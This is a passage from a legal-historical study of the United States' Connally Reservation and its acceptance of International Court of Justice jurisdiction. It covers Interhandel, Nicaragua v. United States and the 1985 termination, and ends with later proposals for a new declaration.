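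Review for good faith offered a way to save the declaration. If the judges can reject a dishonest determination, the state has accepted a real obligation, though a loose one. Norway invoked the French clause but told the Court that a government would abuse its rights if it used such a clause in a case that was manifestly not domestic, and that the Court could then proceed. Switzerland argued similarly in Interhandel. Lauterpacht had taken this view in a 1953 report to the UN's International Law Commission, but he gave it up when he studied the question as a judge. He reasoned that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can decide whether the state has met it, and the clause denied the Court that role. The judges would also have to examine the merits in depth before they could tell a weak claim of domestic jurisdiction from a dishonest one.

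Two other judges in Interhandel, Helge Klaestad, the Court's president, and Enrique Armand-Ugon, would have disregarded the self-judging words and kept the rest of the declaration. Percy Spender agreed with Lauterpacht that the whole declaration was invalid. Severing the words would have given the United States the declaration that the Foreign Relations Committee first recommended. The objection to severing them is that the Senate had considered that text and changed it. The same problem still arises with reservations to treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not specify the effect of an invalid reservation, as Linderfalk points out in *Why Severability?*, and decision-makers have developed two approaches.

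Herbert Briggs, an American international lawyer, made a different argument, which Gross reports and develops in a modified form. Every UN member has accepted the Statute, including Article 36(6), as part of the Charter. Briggs argued that a state cannot take that consent back in a later declaration, so once a claimant has properly filed a case, the Court has power to rule on any objection to its jurisdiction, including a self-judging one. This explains why the judges may review a state's determination, but not why a state that openly refused such review should be held to the rest of its declaration.

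Hager's letter strengthened Lauterpacht's position. As long as the United States argued that good faith limited the clause, it could say it had accepted a real obligation. But in May 1960 it told the Court that even an arbitrary determination ended the case. That comes close to the promise Lauterpacht had described, one that binds only as long as the promisor wishes. The evidence on severance is less one-sided than he allowed, because the Senate never voted on the resolution without Connally's words.

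### The campaign for repeal

These cases gave new arguments to Americans who wanted the words removed. Time magazine reported that a group of prominent citizens, including Judge Learned Hand, had begun a public campaign for repeal. The lawyer Louis Sohn warned, much as Preuss had in 1946, that American claims on behalf of investors abroad would probably founder "on a rock of our own making". Charles Rhyne, who chaired the American Bar Association's committee on world peace through law, blamed the clause for the Court's "empty courtroom".

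Sohn's point follows directly from Norwegian Loans, but Rhyne's is harder to establish. According to *World Law*, by April 1960 the Court had decided only four cases on the merits that claimants had brought under its compulsory jurisdiction. Only one of the Court's judgments had rested on a self-judging clause. Such clauses may have deterred governments from suing, but nobody can count the suits that were never filed. Few states had accepted the optional clause, and many of those had attached other exclusions.

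The clause had defenders in the Senate, including Barry Goldwater of Arizona. Interhandel gave some support to the fear of foreign judges that Connally had voiced in 1946. Fourteen of fifteen judges had refused to accept that the seizure of an American company's shares under an American statute was a domestic matter. A senator who distrusted the Court could reasonably worry that it would refuse to treat other matters as domestic. But the dispute also involved a 1946 agreement between Switzerland and the Allies and the rights of neutrals in wartime, a subject international law had long governed. The United States had won the case without needing the clause.

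Another defense was that the clause did little harm. *The Connally Reservation Revisited and, Hopefully, Contained*, a 1971 editorial comment, quotes Becker as doubting in 1958 that the clause, if the United States applied it fairly, would exclude anything that international law did not already exclude. This is an odd reason to keep the clause, because its only effect would then be to permit unfair use, by the United States and by opponents such as Bulgaria.

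The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on Humphrey's resolution on 27 January and 17 February 1960, and on 29 March it voted 9 to 7 to postpone further action. Even with the committee's approval, the resolution would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. The committee voted more than six weeks before Hager's letter, while the government was still telling the Court that good faith limited the clause. The New York City bar's committee on international law was still writing of "pending repeal" in February 1964, but the clause stayed in the declaration until the declaration ended.

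### Later rulings on good faith

The Court never decided whether the American clause was valid. The United States chose not to invoke it against Nicaragua in 1984, and no later case raised it. The Court did rule on similar language in a treaty.

In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 convention between the two countries required them to help each other in criminal matters, but let either refuse if it considered that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France refused. Djibouti sued in 2006, and France then agreed to the Court's jurisdiction.

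In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the Court held that the word "considers" gave France very wide discretion, but that France had to use it in good faith. France had refused to hand over the file because it contained intelligence documents, and the judges reviewed this reason and accepted that it fell within the exception. They found France in breach of a separate duty to tell Djibouti why it had refused. The test was lenient because the judges asked only whether France had a reason of the kind that the convention allowed, not whether handing over the file would really have harmed France.

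The ruling undercuts the broader idea that a state which keeps a decision for itself also escapes legal review of how it decides, but it does not settle the argument over the American clause. France had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction and was using the exception to justify its conduct, so nobody doubted that the judges could examine it. Under the Connally Reservation, the state's determination decided whether the Court had jurisdiction at all. Lauterpacht's objection to good-faith review applies with full force only in that situation.

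Trade law has moved the same way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and can check whether the state is acting in good faith and whether its measures have a plausible link to its security. The panel found that Russia had met these conditions. The United States, which took part as a third party, argued that the exception was wholly self-judging. In December 2022, other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum, and the United States denied that they had any authority to review that defense.

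## Nicaragua v. United States and the attempt to withdraw consent before the suit

In July 1979 the Sandinista movement overthrew Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. The Reagan administration accused the new government of arming rebels in El Salvador. From late 1981 the administration financed, trained and armed the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels who operated largely from Honduras. In early 1984 people working for the Central Intelligence Agency mined Nicaraguan harbors, and the mines damaged merchant ships from several countries. Nicaragua complained to the UN Security Council, where the United States vetoed a draft resolution on 4 April.

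On Friday 6 April, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General by letter that the 1946 declaration would no longer apply to disputes with any Central American state or disputes arising out of events in Central America. The change would take effect immediately and last two years, "notwithstanding the terms of the aforesaid declaration", which required six months' notice of termination. Shultz said he wanted to help regional peace negotiations. Nicaragua filed its suit on Monday 9 April.

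Jennings wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings* (1984) that the United States had acted only hours before the filing and with this suit in mind. Nicaragua conceded that the two countries' declarations gave the Court no power to hear the case if the letter was already in effect on 9 April.

On 10 May the International Court of Justice refused an American request to strike the case from the list and unanimously ordered the United States to stop mining the ports. It then considered jurisdiction in a separate phase. At the hearings in October, Louis Sohn, who had once warned that the Connally Reservation would defeat American claims, argued for the United States, and Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, argued for Nicaragua. On 26 November 1984 the Court ruled against the United States on every question.

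| Question | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction under the optional clause | 11 to 5 | Mosler, Oda, Ago, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Jurisdiction under a 1956 friendship treaty, for disputes about that treaty | 14 to 2 | Ruda, Schwebel |
| Jurisdiction to hear the case | 15 to 1 | Schwebel |
| Admissibility of the application | 16 to 0 | None |

### Nicaragua's unfinished acceptance

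Nicaragua could use the American declaration only if it had accepted the same obligation itself. It had never made a declaration under the present Statute, so it relied on a one-sentence declaration of 24 September 1929, in which its delegate unconditionally accepted the jurisdiction of the Permanent Court. Article 36(5) of the present Statute carries such declarations over to the International Court of Justice if they are "still in force".

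Nicaragua had signed the treaty to join the Permanent Court but had never completed ratification. Its legislature approved ratification in 1935, and in November 1939 its foreign ministry telegraphed the League of Nations that the ratification document would follow. The League never received it, and in 1942 a League lawyer warned Nicaragua that the obligation had no effect without it. Nicaragua's representative suggested to the judges that wartime attacks on shipping might explain why the document never arrived, but he could not show that anyone had sent it.

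The majority accepted that the declaration had not bound Nicaragua before 1945. They reasoned that it was still valid, had no expiry date, and would have become binding at any time if Nicaragua had ratified the old treaty. In their view, Nicaragua's ratification of the UN Charter, with the new Statute attached, in September 1945 had the same effect. They cited in support the French text of Article 36(5), which covers declarations made for a period that has not yet expired.

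This reading is hard to reconcile with how governments drafted the article. Jennings pointed out that the French delegate had said that wording improved the phrasing without changing the substance, and that the Chinese, Russian and Spanish texts apparently follow the English. *Separate opinion of Judge Oda* (Oda, 1984) added that the Permanent Court's last report listed Nicaragua among the signatories of the optional clause but not among the 29 states bound by it. In Israel's suit over its airliner, the Court had also treated Bulgaria's declaration as lapsed, even though it had been fully binding. The majority answered that Bulgaria, unlike Nicaragua, had not taken part in the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, and had joined the UN long after the Permanent Court closed.

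The majority also relied on Nicaragua's conduct. Since its first yearbook, for 1946–47, the Court had listed Nicaragua among the states that accepted compulsory jurisdiction. UN publications did the same, and in 38 years Nicaragua never objected. The majority treated this silence as consent. They added that the Court would probably have held Nicaragua to its declaration if another state had sued it in those years.

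The United States replied that consent by silence would make the system uncertain. It produced a 1943 dispatch in which its ambassador reported that Nicaragua was not legally bound, and a record of a 1956 conversation in which Nicaragua's ambassador admitted to "some doubt". Jennings objected that the yearbooks carried a disclaimer and footnotes about the missing ratification, so a careful reader would have known of the problem.

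Conduct is nevertheless a better basis for the ruling than the text. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, the American judge Stephen Schwebel conceded that Nicaragua might well have been unable to deny its declaration if the United States had sued it. He thought that a state which knew its declaration was defective should not also benefit from it as a claimant. But a state that others can sue already bears the burden that the optional clause requires in exchange for the right to sue. The majority called Nicaragua's position "wholly unique" because the Court's own publications had helped to create it. Few other governments could therefore use the same argument.

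Pax (1985), in *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*, called the judgment an unprecedented departure from settled rules on consent. He contrasted it with the Permanent Court's refusal in 1923 to give an opinion on Eastern Karelia because Russia had not agreed to take part. But Russia had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction, while the United States had accepted it in a general declaration and kept that declaration for 38 years. The criticism is stronger against the Court's treatment of Nicaragua's declaration than against its treatment of the American one.

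### Why six months' notice bound the United States

The American lawyers argued that Shultz's letter only modified the declaration, so the promise of notice before termination did not apply. The judges found that it made no difference whether the letter was called a modification or a termination, because it was meant to end part of the American acceptance for two years and the notice period covered both. Judge Schwebel agreed that the letter amounted to a limited termination.

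The majority reasoned that a state is free to decide whether to make a declaration, how long it will last and what notice will end it. Once made, the declaration creates bilateral commitments with every other state in the system, and those states may rely on its terms. The United States kept the power to change or end its acceptance, but because it had added the six-month notice clause "freely and by its own choice", it had to wait six months for any change to take effect.

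In its 1946 report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told senators that the notice period meant giving up any intention to "withdraw our obligation in the face of a threatened legal proceeding". Nicaragua's lawyers relied on this passage, which describes almost exactly what Shultz attempted.

Jennings based his disagreement on what other governments had done since. He counted at least eleven occasions when states had changed their declarations without having reserved a right to do so, six of them certainly to avoid particular suits. In 1954 Australia changed its declaration to keep a dispute with Japan over pearl fishing out of the Court. In April 1970 Canada excluded disputes over its new Arctic pollution zone, and its prime minister explained that any delay might have let another state sue first. The United States protested against the law creating the zone but accepted that it could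 no longer force Canada into court over it. Jennings concluded that a state could now withdraw or alter its declaration with immediate effect, even to avoid a suit it expected.

Jennings's examples do not quite fit the American case. Oda's opinion has tables that sort declarations by how states could end them, and none of the countries Jennings names appears among those that had promised advance notice. Most of his examples were states that could end their declarations just by giving notice, so an immediate change broke no promise about timing. The practice is good evidence that a state may narrow its acceptance when it fears a suit, but weak evidence of what a state may do after promising to wait.

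The exact date matters because of a rule from the *Nottebohm* case, which Liechtenstein brought against Guatemala in December 1951, the month before Guatemala's five-year declaration expired. In 1953 the Court held that it can still decide a properly filed case if the declaration expires afterward. The same reasoning applies if a state withdraws or changes its declaration. If it required six months' notice, Shultz's letter would have taken effect on 6 October 1984, two days before the hearings on jurisdiction opened. Nicaragua had filed almost six months earlier, so the case would have continued.

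A notice period gives other governments time to sue after they learn that a state is withdrawing its consent. If a state can withdraw at once, the Court's jurisdiction may depend on whether the application reaches the Court before the notice of withdrawal reaches the UN Secretary-General.

### Could the United States borrow Nicaragua's freedom to leave?

As a fallback, the American lawyers argued from reciprocity. Nicaragua's declaration set no term, so in their view Nicaragua could end it at any moment. Under the optional clause, the United States owed jurisdiction only to a state that accepted the same obligation. They argued that it could therefore withdraw its consent toward Nicaragua at once, even if it still owed every other state six months' notice.

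The majority rejected each part of this argument. It held that reciprocity applies to the scope and substance of what states have accepted, including their reservations, but not to the formal conditions for creating or ending an acceptance. A defendant may rely on a limit in the claimant's declaration, but Nicaragua's declaration had none. The Court compares the two declarations on the day of filing, when there are two parties and a defined dispute, and on that day, 9 April, both states were bound by their declarations.

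The majority also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn its consent immediately. By analogy with treaties that say nothing about their duration, they thought good faith required reasonable notice, and three days was too short. Oda was astonished by this analogy, since many governments had expressly reserved the right to end their declarations immediately and nobody treated those declarations as invalid. His objection was reasonable, but the majority did not need the analogy to reject the American argument.

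Schwebel made the fullest case for the United States. He argued that conditions about time can exclude a case just as other conditions can, and that the Court had applied reciprocity to them before. He also cited the Senate committee's report, which said that an opponent could invoke the American limit to disputes "hereafter arising". That condition, however, limits which disputes the Court may hear, and the majority accepted that reciprocity covers such limits. The report supports Nicaragua on how a state may withdraw its consent, which is what a promise of notice governs.

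The argument from fairness is harder to dismiss. Schwebel quoted the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock, who had written in the 1950s that it would be intolerable for one state to be free to leave at any moment while the other remained permanently bound to answer its suits. Oda asked why a state that could withdraw to avoid being sued should be able to stop its opponent from doing the same. By his count, only about a dozen states had committed themselves to a fixed term or a notice period. Schwebel noted that only 47 of the 162 parties to the Statute had accepted the optional clause, which meant the United States had taken on an obligation that most governments had avoided.

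The United States had chosen that burden, though. In 1929 Britain had introduced declarations that a state could end with immediate effect once an initial term had passed, and the Senate could have copied them in 1946. The United States could also have given six months' notice at any time and then replaced its declaration with a more flexible one. Schwebel himself admitted that applying reciprocity before anyone had filed a case "gives rise to complications", because each state's right to withdraw would vary depending on the other state involved, but he did not think this fatal. Applying reciprocity this way would, however, have deprived Nicaragua of the six months' notice that the American declaration promised to every state.

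Oda predicted that the ruling would lead governments to end their declarations or remove their notice clauses. Less than a year later, the United States gave notice that it was ending its declaration.

### Two reservations, one of them unused

The American lawyers could have called the dispute domestic and invoked the Connally Reservation. They wrote in a footnote to their main pleading, without further explanation, that the United States had decided not to do so "on the basis of Nicaragua's pleadings to date" and that it reserved the right to invoke the clause later.

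The United States had plausible reasons not to invoke the domestic-jurisdiction clause. Mining another country's harbors is very far from a domestic matter. Invoking the clause would also have tested the stated American policy against arbitrary determinations and invited a ruling on whether the clause was valid. Schwebel had told the Senate in 1960 that he agreed with Lauterpacht that the clause made the whole declaration void. He still saw great force in that view but did not rely on it in 1984, mainly because the United States itself treated its declaration as valid.

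The United States relied on the Vandenberg reservation, which excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless all affected treaty parties were also parties to the case. Nicaragua had cited four such treaties, including the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States. The United States adopted the narrower reading of the reservation and named El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica as the parties that a ruling would affect.

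The majority postponed deciding whether the multilateral treaty reservation applied. They said they could not tell which states a judgment would affect until they knew its likely outcome, since a dismissal on the facts would affect none of them. They also held that the reservation could not remove the whole case, because Nicaragua had based some claims on customary law. Jennings agreed with the delay. Schwebel objected that a limit on jurisdiction loses much of its purpose if a state must argue the entire case before it can use it. This was a real burden, and the United States chose not to argue the rest of the case.

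### The friendship treaty

Nicaragua also based jurisdiction on a Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. Its jurisdiction clause allowed either side to take a dispute about the treaty to the Court if diplomacy had not settled it. Shultz's letter changed only the 1946 declaration, and the Vandenberg and Connally reservations did not apply to the treaty.

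Nicaragua had not mentioned the treaty when it filed or ever raised it in talks with Washington. The United States argued that either omission defeated the claim. The judges saw no point in making Nicaragua start a new case that it was entitled to bring. Mining a port could plainly raise a dispute about freedom of navigation, which the treaty protected.

Four of the five judges who rejected jurisdiction under the optional clause accepted it under the treaty. Jennings observed that the treaty's jurisdiction clause matched, word for word, the one in the American treaty with Iran, on which the United States had relied in the Tehran embassy case. Oda agreed reluctantly because he worried that the Court might seem to let the case in "through the back door", and he insisted that the case could cover only breaches of specific treaty articles. Schwebel, the fifth judge, dissented because he considered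 the treaty purely commercial.

So even if the United States had won every argument about the declarations, it would still have faced a case, though a much narrower one with no general claim about the use of force or support for the Contras.

### Why the armed conflict did not stop the case

The United States also argued that the Court should decline the case even if it had jurisdiction. Its lawyers said that an unlawful use of force was a matter for the Security Council, that a court could not establish facts in the middle of a conflict, and that the suit would disrupt the Contadora process, a regional peace negotiation. They also said the Court could not rule unless Honduras and Nicaragua's other neighbors took part in the case.

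All sixteen judges found the application admissible, including Schwebel, who said he was not convinced by the objections at that stage. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security, but the Court held that "primary" does not mean "exclusive". The Court can decide the legal questions in a conflict even if the Council makes political decisions about it. The Charter calls self-defense a right, which implies there is law for a court to apply. If fighting made evidence hard to obtain, the party with the burden of proof might fail to meet it, but that was no reason to refuse to hear the case.

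American practice also weakened the objection. The Court recalled that in the 1950s the United States had brought seven cases over attacks on its military aircraft. Those cases failed only because the other governments had not consented to jurisdiction.

The Court reasoned that a judgment would bind only the two parties, and that neighboring states could sue separately or ask to intervene. El Salvador had asked to intervene in August 1984, but in October the Court rejected its request for the jurisdictional phase without holding a hearing. The Court's reliance on intervention as a safeguard would have been more persuasive if it had first heard El Salvador, the only neighbor that had tried to intervene.

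### The United States leaves and the Court goes on

On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case. It told the Court that the November judgment was plainly wrong in both fact and law. The State Department added that much of its evidence was secret and that it would not show it to a court that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

The judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were sound. They heard five witnesses for Nicaragua in September 1985 and drew on public statements by American officials. One witness, the former CIA analyst David MacMichael, acknowledged under questioning from Schwebel that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981. The American defense depended mainly on what happened in later years, but no American lawyer was there to question him further or to offer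 evidence about that period.

The Court gave its judgment on 27 June 1986. Oda, Schwebel and Jennings were the three dissenters wherever the vote was 12 to 3.

| Holding | Votes |
|---|---|
| The Vandenberg reservation applied | 11 to 4 |
| Collective self-defense did not justify the American actions | 12 to 3 |
| Arming, training and financing the Contras was unlawful intervention | 12 to 3 |
| Direct attacks on Nicaraguan ports and other targets were an unlawful use of force | 12 to 3 |
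| Mining the harbors broke customary law | 12 to 3 |
| Mining the harbors broke the 1956 treaty | 14 to 1 |
| The United States should have warned shipping about the mines | 14 to 1 |
| The United States must stop its unlawful acts and pay for breaches of customary law | 12 to 3 |
| The United States must pay for breaches of the 1956 treaty | 14 to 1 |

The Vandenberg reservation kept the Court from deciding the claims under the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, so a ruling on that defense under the UN Charter would affect El Salvador, which was not a party to the case. But the Court held that customary law contained its own rules against force and intervention, largely matching those in the treaties, and it ruled against the United States under those rules.

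In 1984 Schwebel warned that a ruling on self-defense that did not apply the Charter would be artificial, because the Charter was the law both countries had actually agreed to. The objection is strong, since the Court found much of its evidence of custom in UN resolutions and in states' attitudes to the Charter. But the reservation excludes disputes "arising under a multilateral treaty" and does not mention custom. The Senate had rejected Eugene Millikin's amendment, which would have kept most customary law out of American cases.

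On self-defense, the majority held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not in itself an armed attack. They also found that El Salvador had not declared itself the victim of an attack or asked for American help when the United States began to act. Schwebel disputed the facts at length and argued that Nicaragua had sustained the Salvadoran rebellion. Jennings thought that arms combined with other support could amount to an armed attack, and that the majority had defined self-defense too narrowly.

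The Court ruled for the United States on some points. It refused to hold the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States controlled the operations in which they occurred. The Court also declined to award an interim sum of $370.2 million and left the amount of compensation to a later stage.

### From judgment to discontinuance

Two days before the judgment, the US House of Representatives voted for $100 million in new aid to the Contras, and the aid became law in October 1986. On 31 July the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment, and on 28 October it vetoed another. Nicaragua then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 3 November the Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for full and immediate compliance, but it had no power to enforce the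 resolution.

Nicaragua filed its claim for compensation in March 1988, and the United States did not respond. In February 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinista president, Daniel Ortega, with Violeta Chamorro, whose government wanted American aid and better relations with the United States. On 12 September 1991 her government told the Court that it was giving up all further claims in the case, and referred to agreements with the United States on economic development. The United States welcomed the decision, and on 26 September the Court's president removed the case from the list. The judges had never fixed an amount, and the United States had paid no compensation under the judgment.

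## The 1985 decision to end general acceptance

On 7 October 1985 George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General that the United States was ending its 1946 declaration. The declaration required six months' notice, so American acceptance ended on 7 April 1986. The Court had ruled against the United States on jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case in November 1984, but it did not rule on the merits until June 1986. The notice did not affect that case, which Nicaragua had filed eighteen months earlier.

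At first the government planned a smaller step. In a draft of its January 1985 statement on leaving the proceedings, it promised to "clarify" its acceptance so that it plainly excluded cases of this kind. The draft is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later chief justice. By October the government had decided to end the acceptance. Narrowing it would have been no faster, because the Court had ruled that a change needed the same six months' notice as termination. The government may also have had a deadline in mind, though the timing may be a coincidence. Shultz's letter of April 1984 excluded Central American disputes for two years, so by its own terms the exclusion would have run out on 6 April 1986, the day before the termination took effect.

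The United States remained a party to the Court's Statute and could still sue and be sued under treaties and special agreements. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Letter and Statement concerning Termination of Acceptance* (1985) appeared with a statement on sending the Court a dispute with Italy over the American companies Raytheon and Machlett. The Christian Science Monitor's October 1985 editorial, *Going to court -- sometimes*, called the decision understandable but unfortunate. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman from Iowa, said at a House hearing on 30 October that it lowered the country to the level of "international scofflaw", as quoted in the History News Network's *Isn't It Time We Rejoin the World Court?*

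Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 4 December 1985. According to *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Ende, 1986), he conceded that the weaknesses in the Court's membership and in the 1946 declaration were not new. The United States had tolerated them for almost forty years, until the Court agreed to judge an American military operation.

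### Few members, and a way to join just in time

The State Department complained that other countries had not followed the American example of 1946. By Sofaer's count, only 47 of the 162 states entitled to accept compulsory jurisdiction had done so. In 1934, 42 of the 54 members of the League of Nations had accepted the jurisdiction of the earlier Permanent Court. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain and the United States had current declarations. Of the states that had accepted, Ende counted 22 that could end their declarations on the day they gave notice, and 17 that had reserved a right to change at least some of their terms immediately.

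These figures are accurate, but the United States may be partly responsible for them. D'Amato (1986), in *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*, cites the law professor Thomas Franck's view that the Connally Reservation made the American example look hollow and discouraged other governments from joining. Five other countries (Liberia, Malawi, Mexico, the Philippines and Sudan) also still had self-judging clauses in their declarations in 1985. That does not show why other governments stayed out, and a better American declaration is unlikely to have brought in the Soviet Union.

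Low membership is a weak reason to leave, because states that stayed out could not use the optional clause to sue the United States either. Each additional member would have been another state that the United States could sue and that could sue it in turn.

The arrangement was unequal mainly because a government could choose when to join. It could stay out for years to avoid being sued, then deposit a declaration and file a case within days. Portugal did this to India in December 1955, and the Court allowed it. D'Amato acknowledged that the 1946 declaration rewarded this tactic and so discouraged other countries from accepting jurisdiction early.

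This complaint was sound, but Britain had dealt with the problem in 1957 by refusing to answer suits from any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing. By 1985 seven other countries had similar terms. The United States could have adopted one at any time by giving six months' notice, though it would not have stopped Nicaragua's suit, because the Court held that Nicaragua's acceptance dated back to 1945.

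### Had acceptance been useless?

In its press statement, the State Department said that "we have never been able to use our acceptance" to bring other states before the Court, although the United States had been sued three times. France had sued in 1950 over American rights in Morocco, then Switzerland over Interhandel, and finally Nicaragua.

D'Amato called the statement misleading. He wrote that the United States had considered suing other states several times since 1946 but had held back because it feared they would use the Connally Reservation against it. It had been free to file, and did file against Bulgaria under the 1946 declaration, but dropped the case after Bulgaria invoked the reservation.

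The department was right about the results. In forty years the declaration had not produced a judgment for the United States as claimant, and the American victory over Iran in the Tehran embassy case rested on treaties. But the department blamed the system for a failure that came at least partly from the terms the Senate had added. The declaration had also been a light burden, since the United States had been sued under it only three times, and the Court dismissed one of those suits at the American government's request.

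It is less certain that a better declaration would have been useful. D'Amato expected it to help Americans who invested, traded or travelled abroad, because many of their grievances against foreign governments fell outside any treaty with a jurisdiction clause. That is plausible, but he did not estimate how many such claims existed or how many were against the 46 other states that had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

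### The use of force

The government also had a more fundamental objection to the Nicaragua case itself. In the draft held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, it argued that nobody had ever intended the Court to resolve ongoing armed conflicts, and that self-defense was a sovereign right that a lawsuit must not compromise. Sofaer told the Senate committee that the law on aggression, self-defense and intervention was highly controversial. In his view, a government that let judges settle such questions would put its sovereignty and security at risk.

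Every judge, including the American Stephen Schwebel, had rejected the argument that the Court must refuse a case because fighting was under way. But a government could still exclude such cases in its declaration, as El Salvador, India, Israel, Kenya, Malawi, Malta, Mauritius and Sudan had done for some form of armed hostilities. *Compulsory Jurisdiction Under Optional Clause History and Practice*, a 1987 book chapter, argues that the United States could have avoided Nicaragua's suit by amending its declaration with reservations like those of Britain and other states. That is largely right about the optional clause, provided the amendment had taken effect before Nicaragua filed, but a narrower case under the 1956 friendship treaty would still have gone ahead.

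On 3 December 1985, the day before he testified, Sofaer answered this in a letter to D'Amato. He wrote that "clever drafting" could not protect the United States from judges who refused to give a reservation its intended effect. D'Amato conceded that the Court had interpreted its own jurisdiction liberally, but he saw no evidence that it had ignored the clear meaning of words.

The judgment of June 1986 supports D'Amato more than Sofaer. The Court applied the Vandenberg reservation and declined to rule on the claims under the UN Charter. Ende had read the 1984 judgment on jurisdiction as implying that a claimant could get around the reservation by adding claims under customary law, and in 1986 the Court did reach much the same result under customary law. But the reservation covered only disputes arising under treaties. An exclusion for disputes about armed conflict would have applied whichever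 source of law the claimant relied on.

D'Amato also argued that the United States could limit any damage by ending its acceptance on six months' notice. This was a poor answer, because cases filed before the notice ran out would still continue, and the Nicaragua case went on for seven years.

### Doubts about the judges

In a draft held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, the government complained that eleven of the sixteen judges came from countries that did not accept compulsory jurisdiction. Two came from members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and this was one reason the government withheld secret evidence. The government also accused the Court of rushing to a decision and warned that UN bodies had become politicized against Western democracies. Sofaer told senators that at least some judges would probably consider how their decisions affected their standing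 with the UN majority, which has a say in electing them.

Some of the voting fits this suspicion. The five judges who opposed jurisdiction under the optional clause came from the United States, Britain, Japan, West Germany and Italy, all American allies. But the French judge voted with the majority, and in 1986 the French, Italian and Norwegian judges found that American support for the Contras was unlawful.

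A judge's vote in 1984 had little to do with whether the judge's country had accepted compulsory jurisdiction. The judges from West Germany and Italy, which had not accepted it, sided with the United States, while those from India and Nigeria, which had, sided with Nicaragua. Secret evidence was a more serious problem, because any government would hesitate to show intelligence to a judge from a hostile country. But that is a reason to keep certain disputes out of the Court, and it has no bearing on a claim about an investment or a boundary.

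The government's broader charge, that it could not expect a fair hearing, is difficult to test because it withdrew from the case before presenting its defense. The judges' votes do not establish bias, though they are too few to rule it out.

### The argument from sovereignty

Yale Pines (1984) made a more sweeping argument in *The Case for Ignoring the World Court*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization in Washington. He was defending the exclusion of Central American disputes, and wrote on 12 April 1984, a year and a half before the exit, but much of his case is a better argument for leaving altogether.

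Pines asked what right a group of foreign jurists, including judges from the Soviet Union, Poland and Syria, had to issue rulings that bound the United States. He argued that Americans had resisted such transfers of power since George Washington warned against foreign alliances, and that even the NATO treaty did not automatically commit the country to war. He also thought the Court was nearly useless. It had handled 42 disputes between states from 1945 to 1981, and only six new ones after 1966. Most concerned fishing, the seabed or minor boundaries. India and France had refused to take part in cases against them in 1973, so he thought the United States was behaving as other countries did.

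His figures on the caseload support the view that the United States had little to lose by leaving, but they also suggest that staying carried little risk. The argument about sovereignty is a coherent reason to refuse general jurisdiction, or to withdraw from it with proper notice, as the government did in 1985. It does not justify ignoring the Court in April 1984. Pines wrote that no one denied the American right to keep the Court out. But the United States had promised other states six months' notice, and the judges had to decide whether it could disregard that promise.

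### Drafts of a new declaration

Lawyers who opposed the exit soon drafted replacement declarations. *ABA Committee on International Courts Reports on Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Zagaris, 1985) summarizes a report by a committee D'Amato chaired, which concluded that a new declaration could meet the government's objections. D'Amato and Ende each published a draft in 1986. Louis Sohn, who had argued the American case on jurisdiction in 1984, proposed a limited acceptance in *Suggestions for the Limited Acceptance of Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court* (1988). In August 1994 the American Bar Association's governing body adopted the full text of a new declaration, which appears in the association's *Reports to the House of Delegates* (1995).

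| Subject | 1946 declaration | D'Amato | Ende | American Bar Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic matters | Excluded, as the United States determines | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Multilateral treaties | Excluded unless all affected parties join the case | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Suits by states that accepted less than twelve months earlier | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
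| Armed force | Allowed | Court may declare the law but order nothing | Excluded | Allowed, except for action under certain UN or regional decisions |
| Ending the declaration | Six months' notice | Six months, or the other state's shorter period | Immediate | Six months, or the other state's shorter period |

The bar association's draft accepted jurisdiction over all four classes of dispute in Article 36(2), but only for disputes arising after the new declaration. Ende had proposed keeping the 1946 starting date, because a new one would also bar American claims over forty years of earlier disputes.

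The association kept the 1946 exclusion for disputes that the parties had agreed to send to another tribunal. It copied Britain's rule against late acceptances and its exclusion for states that accept jurisdiction only for one dispute. It also excluded disputes about action taken under decisions of the Security Council, or of a regional organization that meets the Charter's requirements. The United States could change or end the declaration on six months' notice, but if another state could end its own declaration with less notice or none, the United States could do the same against that state.

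The association's working group saw no need for a reservation excluding domestic matters, because the UN Charter already protects them. It objected to the self-judging version because of reciprocity and the conflict with Article 36(6), both of which Morse and Pepper had raised in 1946.

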